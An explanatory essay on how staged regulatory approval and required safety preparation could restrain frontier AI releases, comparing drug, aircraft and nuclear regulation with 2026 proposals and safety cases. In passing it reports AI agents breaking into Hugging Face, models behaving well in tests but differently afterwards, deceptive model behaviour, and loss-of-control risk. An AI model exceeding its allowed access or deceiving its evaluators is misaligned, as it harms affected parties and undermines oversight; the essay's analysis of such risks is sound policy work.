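# Staged approval and required preparation as restraints on the release of frontier AI

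## What release conditions are and how they could restrain a developer

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build such models, including Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). A release condition is anything that a company must do, or that someone else must grant, before the company may train a frontier model, use it internally or release it. The condition might be a regulator's approval, completed tests, a written argument that the model is safe, or a wait of some weeks.

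In 2023, OpenAI argued for licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of state and international AI rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law that would put conditions on making frontier models as well as selling them. Developers already do much of what such conditions require, so supporters' assumption that the conditions change what developers do needs checking.

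### Where a condition can sit

Developers begin building a model with pretraining, in which they run enormous amounts of text, images and other data through it. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A condition on starting pretraining applies before the model exists. Anthropic imposed one on itself when it moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions.

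Later training turns the raw model into a useful one. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Gains in capability increasingly come from this stage and from extra computation when the model is used, so a test run straight after pretraining would miss much of what the finished model can do. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

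The next stage is internal use, when the developer's own staff and systems work with the model before, or without, a public release. It typically lasts weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases. OpenAI did introduce a condition at this stage for its Astra model, a mandatory alignment evaluation before wider internal use. Anthropic is trying a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass between finishing a model and using it for a stated purpose. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic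 CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Release takes several forms. In a limited release, only selected users get access. In a general release, any customer can use the model, but it stays on servers that the developer controls. An open-weight release publishes the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, for anyone to download. Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* distinguishes hosted models from open ones by whether users hold the model themselves. Customers of a hosted model do not, so the developer can still monitor how they use it and cut them off. After an open-weight release, the developer cannot recall the model, so a condition that fails at that point cannot be applied again. Developers also keep updating models after release, so a rule has to specify which updates count as new releases.

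Amodei's outline covers most of this sequence. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports that the outline would require risk assessments when a new frontier model starts training, when internal use starts, and at general release, and would let an authority block any of these steps if the risk were unacceptable (*Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026).

### Approval, preparation and their neighbours

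Staged approval is a release condition under which a model must pass several decision points in order and can be stopped at each. OpenAI has parts of such a sequence internally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards: sandboxed containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access. The mandatory evaluation before Astra's wider internal use is the kind of decision point that staged approval needs. OpenAI does this review itself, but a public body could do it instead, as happens with new drugs and aircraft.

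Required preparation is a release condition under which the developer must first complete certain steps, such as running tests, adding safeguards, improving security or waiting for a set period. Many proposals combine it with approval. Amodei has suggested a system of checkpoints tied to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company policy or a law requires more safeguards. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that a model that reached a threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance. Gathering the evidence is preparation, and deciding that it is sufficient is approval. If a developer had completed every required step but the reviewer remained unconvinced, the developer could release the model if only preparation were required, but would have to wait if approval were required too.

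Companies set their own release conditions in safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists among the frameworks' shared features commitments to halt deployment, and even development, if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that some developers treat a threshold as a point at which they will not release a model, while others treat it as one of several levels, each requiring a particular set of protections. Some frameworks also call for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

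Disclosure duties, liability and outright bans are related to release conditions but differ from them. Disclosure duties require a developer to share information. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. They require developers to publish their safety frameworks, but no official has to accept a framework before a model is released. Liability applies after harm has occurred. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing among other incidents a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei wants release conditions in addition to liability, and in a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he adds that complying with regulation should not shield a company from paying for harm it carelessly causes. Under an outright ban, nothing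 the developer does can earn permission to release. These categories overlap in practice, since a condition that nobody can meet is a ban, and a duty to publish a report before launch is a light release condition.

### How a condition can restrain

Release conditions restrain a developer most directly by letting someone block a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks that the government have the power to stop, or at least discourage, the release of models with a serious chance of causing a catastrophe. A reviewer can also delay a release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a release gate at which a regulator who is not persuaded by the test results could require more tests, more safeguards or further training. These powers can work even when no one uses them, because a developer that expects a refusal has reason to fix the model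 first.

Meeting release conditions also takes time and money. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and expanded monitoring. The tighter security caused "significant costs and delays", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered. Such burdens slow a careful developer as much as a careless one, and they restrain a rich company less than a poor one. The delay improves safety only if people use it to find and repair faults.

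A condition can also work by revealing facts, through tests and reports, to people who can react, such as regulators, customers, investors, journalists or a company's own staff. When Anthropic gave Mythos a limited release in April 2026, reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities led a White House hostile to AI regulation to briefly consider a government review before release, though CSIS notes that the eventual order was voluntary. The weakness is that developers write most of the reports, and thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

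Visibility also matters for conditions that a company imposes on itself. A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because breaking it would be slow, visible or damaging to whoever made it. If a company can break its safety framework privately and without consequences, its rivals have little reason to hold back in response to it.

### What would have happened otherwise

A release condition restrains a developer to the extent that it changes what the developer does. Even a strictly worded condition does not restrain a developer that would have met it anyway.

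The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and that OpenAI released it on August 7, which is 20 business days later. A rule requiring 20 business days between an outside evaluator's first access and the launch would therefore not have delayed GPT-5, but it would have substantially delayed a company that gave evaluators three days.

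The evidence that release conditions restrain developers is indirect, because nobody can observe what a developer would have done without them. OpenAI's August pause followed both the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety framework. The framework may have caused the pause, or the break-in may have been enough by itself. Approval rates are also hard to interpret. A regulator that approves every application may be applying little scrutiny, or it may be so demanding that developers apply only when they are ready. Scholars who study whether treaties change what states do face the same problem, since governments often sign treaties that require only what they already intended to do.

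Delaying a release could also shift a developer's work to internal use of the model. During an eight-week delay, for example, a developer might use the model to build its successor, giving up sales but perhaps nothing else.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion has finished training a model. Releasing it is worth $50 million a week, and the required preparation takes eight weeks. Skipping the preparation would therefore gain the developer 8 × $50 million = $400 million. Suppose for now that the developer considers only money, and that the preparation delays the release but costs nothing to carry out.

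| Rule | Expected cost of skipping | Net gain from skipping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain fine of $1 million | $1 million | $399 million | Skip |
| Fine of 3% of revenue, 30% chance of detection | 0.3 × $600 million = $180 million | $220 million | Skip |
| Fine of 10% of revenue, 30% chance of detection | 0.3 × $2 billion = $600 million | −$200 million | Prepare |
| No release without prior approval, which requires the preparation | The whole early release | None | Prepare |

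The $1 million fine is certain to be imposed but would not deter the company, because it is only 0.25% of the $400 million gain. A fine tied to revenue can deter it, but only above a break-even point. With a 30% chance of detection, the fine must exceed $400 million ÷ 0.3, or about $1.33 billion, which is 6.7% of the company's revenue. Raising the chance of detection to 60% would halve that figure.

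A power to block release changes the developer's decision by removing the gain from skipping preparation, provided that the developer cannot release without approval. Suppose instead that the developer may release freely, and the regulator must discover the missing preparation, again with a 30% chance, before it can order the model off the market until the work is complete. Even if the regulator acts on the first day, the developer keeps a 70% chance of gaining $400 million, an expected value of $280 million, so it skips the preparation. A timeout rule, which settles what happens to a release if the reviewer has not decided by the deadline, matters for the same reason. If approval is automatic after four weeks and an overworked reviewer has not decided by then, the developer regains half of the eight weeks, or $200 million.

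If a rival expects to release in week six, and whichever company releases second earns $10 million a week less for a year, waiting costs the developer a further $520 million. The gain from skipping rises to $920 million, and the 10% fine that worked before is no longer enough. The gain stays at $400 million if the rival is not due until week twenty, or if the same condition delays the rival by eight weeks, to week fourteen, because in both cases the developer still releases first.

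Anthropic faced this problem in the summer of 2022, when it finished a chatbot, Claude, and held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "substantial", since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Starting early makes waiting less expensive. If the developer does five of the eight weeks' work while later training is still running, it delays release by only three weeks, at a cost of $150 million, and the 3% fine becomes large enough to deter it from releasing unprepared. If it privately expects an unprepared release to bring $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers, it will prepare even without a rule. It would then comply with every rule in the table without being restrained by any of them.

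There are four positions in the debate over release conditions. Advocates of approval want to require a regulator's consent before a company releases a frontier model. A second group would require developers to show evidence that they are prepared for their model's risks. Opponents of approval before release argue that the delay and lost competition would outweigh the gain in safety. Others argue that release is the wrong point at which to restrain developers, because serious dangers can arise while a model is still inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) and AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* both make this argument.

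## The case for approval by a regulator before release

Supporters of approval worry most about AI that helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out large cyberattacks or escapes human control. Recalling the product would not undo the harm, and a company cannot pay out more in damages than it owns. In 2025 Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A developer that takes such a risk keeps the profit but exposes everyone to the danger, so it will tend to accept more risk than the public would. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a full approval scheme for frontier models, gives this imbalance as one reason to regulate.

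Developers also know far more about their models than outsiders do. They choose which tests to run and, for the most part, which results to publish. Under an approval rule, a company would have to produce the evidence before releasing a model, and a regulator with no stake in the launch would decide whether that evidence was good enough.

A developer that takes extra time over safety can lose customers to a competitor that does not, as happened to Anthropic in 2022. Amodei argues that a single company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A legal requirement would hold back rivals too, removing much of the disadvantage of waiting.

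In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that the company thought it too early for binding rules in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws. Mythos Preview's ability to find software vulnerabilities persuaded Amodei that the dangers had become concrete, and he now wants a regulator modelled on the one for aircraft. OpenAI once argued for licensing, but its 2026 proposal would give the government's evaluator no power to block a release.

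### How regulators stop a medicine, an aircraft or a reactor

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as the power to make a firm run tests before it takes a further step, such as selling a product, combined with the power to allow or refuse that step based on the results. Firms follow the testing rules because they need the regulator's consent, and the regulator can judge the product because it has the test results. Drug makers also earn more from new medicines than from old ones, so even a very profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next product.

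In the United States that agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company first tests a new drug on animals. It then checks for basic toxicity in healthy volunteers in Phase I trials, and for safety and effectiveness in patients in Phase II and III trials. The company sends the FDA a huge file of results, and the agency decides whether the drug may go on sale. The agency can later demand more trials, change the label or remove the drug from the market. Amodei says the whole process typically takes seven to eight years.

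Congress built this system in response to disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A law passed the next year made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, but gave the FDA only 60 days to object. If the agency did nothing, the drug could go on sale. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days, required proof that drugs work, and barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it.

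At an earlier stage, the FDA still treats silence as consent, and a company may begin its first human trials 30 days after filing its plans unless the agency objects. The rule for missed deadlines therefore depends on how many people are at risk. A trial on a few dozen volunteers can begin if the FDA does not respond in time, but a drug cannot go on sale to the public until the agency approves it.

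Aircraft makers need separate approvals for the design and for the factory. In type certification, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the manufacturer agree on which safety requirements apply to a new design and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, by analysis, ground tests or test flights. Production certification then establishes that the factory can build aircraft that match the approved design. Each aircraft also needs its own certificate before it may fly. *Certified Safe* credits this system with limiting deaths in American commercial aviation to two between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, a collision over Washington killed 67 people.

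The traditional American process for licensing a nuclear plant requires a construction permit before building starts and an operating licence before the plant runs. An owner can spend billions of dollars building a reactor and still not get permission to run it. Since 1989 companies have also been able to apply for a single combined licence, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must still find that the finished plant meets the licence's criteria before the operator loads fuel.

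These regulators can stop a product partly because other institutions help them. Insurers will not usually pay for an unapproved drug, and doctors and pharmacists who want to keep their licences will not supply it. Airports and insurers expect an aircraft to have its certificates. Reactors are also impossible to build in secret or to move to another country if a permit does not come. A regulator of frontier AI would have few of these advantages, although Carpenter and Ezell point out that the largest training runs need data centres big enough for regulators to detect.

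### Where frontier AI fits badly

Carpenter has spent much of his career studying the FDA, and he and Ezell doubt that governments could simply copy it for AI. The first difficulty is defining the product. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a model's developer or a customer can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new material, or connect it to software that lets it use tools. Either change can make it more dangerous. Doctors can also pool evidence from thousands of patients who take the same drug, whereas a finding about one version of a model may not hold for the next. Finally, an abandoned drug does no harm, but thieves could steal and use a model that its developer never released. Approval might therefore have to begin with the training run or the data centre.

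Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid much of this problem by regulating large developers instead of models, as American law does with banks and insurers. They argue that modern AI systems combine several models with other software, and that any legal trigger tied to a model's characteristics soon goes out of date. Their approach settles who has to comply, but a regulator that wanted to stop a particular release would still need to identify the model and explain what was wrong with it.

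Uncertainty about the harm is a deeper problem. FDA reviewers know to look for liver damage and how to measure it, and drug trials include enough patients for the statistics to be informative. Experts on frontier AI can name some possible disasters but cannot say how likely they are, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Much testing is red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and testers mostly try what they can already think of. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar weakness, because they did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during tests but differently afterwards.

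Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* compares the present state of knowledge to aviation in the 1920s and says there is little prospect of truly certifying a model as safe. Supporters can reply that a regulator need not certify safety in general. Amodei would let the regulator block a release only over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. This limit makes the regulator's job more manageable but gives no protection against dangers outside the list.

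The third difficulty is that AI risks cross borders. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a dangerous model could harm people in countries whose governments never reviewed it. Developers might also move to wherever the rules are weakest. The history of medicines is somewhat reassuring on this last point. European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation, but it tightened over time, and many observers now consider it stricter.

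Carpenter and Ezell also note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that nothing similar exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to enforce companies' obligations after it approves their drugs. Companies owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them (31%) five years later. This supports acting before release, when the regulator can still withhold the approval a company wants.

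Even so, Carpenter and Ezell think governments could keep the central link between mandatory tests and a veto, once the conditions for it exist. Lighter rules, such as registration, incident reports and compulsory disclosure, could help to create those conditions, because officials would learn from them what to measure. Drug regulation developed in a similar way. From 1906 the federal government could inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but it didn't gain a veto over most new drugs until 1938. It also helps that a few rich companies dominate AI, because a regulator can watch a handful of firms more easily than hundreds. Carpenter and Ezell admit that this gradual approach has a serious flaw. People learned from disasters with medicines, but the first disaster with AI might be too large to learn from, which is an argument for strict rules early on.

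### A staged scheme modelled on aviation

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's type certification to frontier models. Its steps run as follows:

1. A company that plans to train a model with more computation than a set threshold must apply to the regulator before it starts.
2. The regulator decides whether to grant a Training Authorization. The company describes the model, gives a timetable, and estimates how the model's capabilities will develop. The regulator also verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
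3. While training proceeds under monitoring, the two sides draw up a Certification Basis, a line-by-line list of what the model must satisfy before release. The company plans experiments to show that it meets each line.
4. After training, the company carries out the experiments, and the regulator checks them against the list.
5. If the model satisfies every line, the regulator issues a deployment card that states the conditions for legal release, along with instructions for keeping the model safe and secure afterwards.

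The regulator can stop a model before training, when the company has spent little on it, and again before release. Setting the requirements before training ends also makes it harder for a company to argue afterwards that whatever its model scored was good enough. Under the scheme, developers would estimate capabilities at checkpoints during training, which would give the regulator early warning. If a model repeatedly exceeded its forecasts, that would be a reason for caution.

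The third step is the hardest with current science. Engineers can calculate the load that a wing must bear, but there is no accepted figure for how reliably a model must refuse to help a would-be bioterrorist. *Certified Safe* listed this problem among its five main challenges: companies might release models or use them, including internally, without permission; regulators would need a complete list of requirements; each requirement would need a reliable experiment; a computation threshold might cover safe models; and the process might slow American innovation. It urged governments and companies to start at once on better evaluations and on defining when a model is ready for release. Two years later, most of the new proposals still depended on unfinished evaluation methods.

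### The designs of 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring approval for frontier models. A June executive order set up a voluntary review up to 30 days before release, and the accord that AI executives signed with President Trump in September was also voluntary, as AP reported. Companies and politicians had still produced several designs for an approval system.

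Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside Amodei's June essay, would require developers to test their models for his four dangers, publish the results, and regularly bring in a qualified outside evaluator. An agency could act on any of four violations: missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluation with too little time or access, or a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

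The essay compares Anthropic's framework with aircraft certification, but the framework is weaker in one important way. An aircraft may not fly until the FAA has certified it, whereas a developer with a clean record could release a model without anyone's consent, and the agency would have to establish a violation before it acted. Anthropic also gives lawmakers the option of requiring the agency to go to court for every penalty. In an emergency the agency might impose a temporary block, but this would lapse in the developer's favour after a set period unless a court upheld it.

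Amodei's November outline goes further, since it would let the authority block training and internal use as well as release. According to Mynavi News, government agencies or licensed private testers would carry out the mandatory tests and audits, and the authority would have to follow defined procedures before halting anything.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department that has since been renamed, would evaluate each model and could recommend changes but not block its release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, so the public would know if it ignored a warning. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that several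 sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper, and that the process should not discourage companies from releasing models in small steps.

OpenAI's position has shifted since then. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), writing as the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules and for shared safety standards on when development should slow or stop. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* repeated the company's support for evaluation before release and promised proposals on pacing "soon". Neither document says a regulator should have a veto.

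Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body that would review models up to 30 days before release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document that circulated in Washington in November, proposes another design, which borrows from the rules for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, and would publish the levels within six months. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards while models were still in development. The document calls for independent testing before AI is deployed in high-risk military and intelligence work, but it gives the examiners no explicit power to veto a commercial release.

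A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 contains the strictest rule on release. Developers could not deploy an advanced model until they had shown that they complied with an Energy Department testing programme, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* adds that violators would face steep daily fines, and that only Congress could change the bill's computation threshold.

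| Design | What triggers review | Who reviews | Time allowed | Power to block or reverse | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Models above 10²⁵ training operations, from developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | Outside evaluators, overseen by an agency | No fixed period | Both, after a listed violation | No rule for reviews; temporary blocks may lapse |
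| Amodei, November | Start of training, internal use, general release | Government or licensed testers | None reported | Yes, including training and internal use | None reported |
| OpenAI, June | Most capable models, before public release | CAISI | A legal deadline, length left open | No | Developer may release |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, November | The model's hazard level | Federal examiners inside the company | Continuous during development | None stated for commercial release | No deadline |
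| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ training operations | Energy Department | None reported | Yes, until the developer shows compliance | None reported |

Other plans in Congress divide authority differently. The Frontier Act, introduced in July 2026, would license private organisations to assess developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators have discussed involving federal courts when the government wants to block a model. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework calls for independent audits before release to verify that developers meet federal safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases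 Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

These designs differ most in what happens when the regulator does not act. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans, the developer can then release the model, but under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill it cannot. A regulator with strong formal powers may therefore restrain developers less than a weaker one whose approval is required before release.

### Too few reviewers, too few tools

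Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's blueprint of the same title, argues that the review OpenAI proposes would bind developers only as far as CAISI could finish on time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each submit six models a year and that each review occupies one team for a month. Two teams could review 24 of the 30 models. Under OpenAI's timeout rule, the other six could be released without a completed review. If developers needed explicit consent instead, those six would still be waiting at the end of the year, and the backlog would grow by about three months of work each year.

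Supporters of approval would rather have models wait in a queue than be released automatically when the regulator misses a deadline, for the same reason that Congress ended automatic approval of new drugs in 1962. A developer in a hurry benefits from an overworked agency if a missed deadline releases its model, but has good reason to lobby for more reviewers if the model must wait. Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews since 1992, and in return the agency works to target dates, but a drug still cannot go on sale without approval when the agency misses one.

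If release requires a regulator's explicit approval, careful developers would face delays when the government fails to hire enough reviewers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that review before release is reasonable in principle but wants published thresholds, limited timelines and accountability. Without them, she argues, outcomes depend on officials' discretion and on a company's political relationships. A law could set a time limit without allowing automatic release when it expires, for example by letting a developer ask a court to order a decision after the deadline.

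Finding enough reviewers may be easier than developing the tools they need. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that a government team could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. She also notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful.

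OpenAI would wait until CAISI had enough expertise before making evaluation mandatory, and Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could begin with lighter powers and strengthen them later. Both plans would leave the most dangerous years with little oversight if capabilities grew faster than the agency. Supporters of approval can answer that in medicine, the regulator's power to refuse approval helped to produce the testing methods. Carpenter and Ezell explain that regulators can set new standards for tests largely because companies need the results to get approval. But those standards also relied on decades of work in pharmacology and statistics, and AI regulators would have far less time.

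### Large companies and the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote two of the most detailed designs, and both companies would be subject to the resulting rules. Khan warns that compulsory audits and evaluations could become an entry cost for any start-up trying to reach the frontier. She also sees a risk in an agency that keeps revising its own standards, because the most technically capable company will usually have the most influence over each revision. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop some of its methods with the firms it evaluates.

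Both companies reply that their rules would spare small developers. Lehane wants the requirements to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt a start-up with $300 million in revenue and $600 million in yearly research spending, however capable its model. That protects newcomers, but it could also exempt one whose model is dangerous, particularly as training becomes cheaper. Anthropic has said that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

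Several safeguards could limit large companies' influence on reviewers. Anthropic proposes that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that no company can choose a lenient one. It would also hold equally capable models to the same standard and let developers challenge decisions in court. Khan adds that American law already requires agencies to consult the public and give reasons before they change binding rules. None of this would stop a company from gaming its reports, and thezvi complains that Anthropic already keeps one safety document for California's law and another for its real decisions.

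Supporters also point out that large companies have even more influence without a regulator, since they now write their own safety rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* makes the same criticism and proposes that federal agencies set the standards and federal employees check compliance. That would reduce the companies' control, although the examiners would still get much of their technical knowledge from the companies.

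Aviation shows how badly relying on a company to check its own product can turn out. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, and the agency's own staff did not fully understand the aircraft's new flight-control software. That software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, and Boeing had to change the software and satisfy the agency before US airlines could fly it again.

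## The case for making developers show that they are prepared

AI developers know their models better than any regulator does, much as Boeing knew the 737 MAX better than its regulators did. Supporters of required preparation expect that gap to last, so they would make developers show before release that they have a model's dangers under control, rather than leave officials to find the problems.

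The burden of proof matters most when evidence is weak. Suppose that after a month of tests nobody can tell whether a model would help a terrorist. The company may release the model if the burden is on the regulator, but has to wait if the burden is on the company itself.

### If-then commitments

The simplest way to put the burden of proof on a developer is an if-then commitment. If a model can do X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay the model until those safeguards are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Companies can make these commitments voluntarily, and governments can turn them into law.

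Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. If a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, then the developer must meet two conditions. It may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting that advice, and it must store the parameters where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them. Both are necessary because anyone who holds the parameters can train away the model's refusals. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

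People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on this promise. Those who think it will arrive next year will expect to need expensive safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect to pay for little more than regular testing. The promise also helps a company plan ahead, which matters because hiring security staff and building strong defences take time.

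Working out whether a model has crossed the line is harder. In the ideal experiment, capable people with no relevant training would try to build the weapon with the model's help, and researchers would compare them with a group that had only textbooks and a search engine. Nobody can run this experiment, because a successful participant would have made a weapon. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe that presents similar difficulties. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat service, see where novices get stuck, and turn the conversations into automatic tests. Most often, they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

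Researchers learn most from these inexpensive tests when a model does badly. A model that cannot answer the questions probably cannot guide someone through making a weapon, but a good score doesn't establish whether a model can. Developers can therefore leave a safety margin by adding the safeguards once tests suggest that the dangerous ability is close.

*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that companies should treat these commitments as they treat their software, by publishing a rough version early, finding its faults through use and revising it. When Karnofsky wrote, the models that worried people most did not exist, so nobody could study them, and mature methods of assessing their risks might take decades. He considers it unrealistic to stop AI development for that long and unwise to leave it unrestricted in the meantime. Critics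 would then do better to ask how often a company revises its commitments, and whether it settles the questions it listed as open, than to complain that the first version lacked rigour.

The weakness of this approach is that a company free to revise a commitment can loosen it just when keeping it starts to cost money. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical promise, made in 2020, to pause AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour, and development has continued. A defender of Karnofsky's approach could answer that the condition was crude, because a deceptive model too weak to do damage hardly justifies a pause. But a company could say something similar about almost any threshold once its model reached it. Revisions would be easier to trust if the company had to explain why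 the risk was still acceptable under the new threshold, which it could do in a safety case.

### The four parts of a safety case

A safety framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case concerns one model in one setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that to comply with its framework, a company might only need to run certain tests and stay below certain thresholds, but in a safety case it would also have to explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough. The reviewer starts by assuming that the model is unsafe, and a record of completed procedures is not enough to overturn that assumption.

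The objective defines "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues give the example of a probability below one in ten million per year that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Makers of self-driving cars often choose a comparison instead, such as being at least as safe as a human driver. Other industries commonly divide risk into three bands: one that is never acceptable, one that needs no further work, and one in between, where the company must do everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. Early safety cases for AI would probably have cruder objectives, such as staying below a capability threshold.

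The scope of a safety case is the set of conditions under which its conclusion holds, including the version of the model, who can use it, the safeguards around it and the period covered. In one sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free account can use a hosted model. The sketch allows for a year of improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer must write a new safety case. An open-weight release makes the scope much harder to limit, because users can retrain the model however they like.

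The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and explains how the evidence supports each one. A developer can argue that its model is not capable enough to cause serious harm (inability) or that safeguards would prevent the harm (control). It can also argue that the model reliably behaves well despite being capable of harm (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified its safety (deference). Inability arguments have the best-established methods, but they no longer apply once a model is capable of serious harm. Developers of these more dangerous models will have to rely on the other arguments, whose methods are less established.

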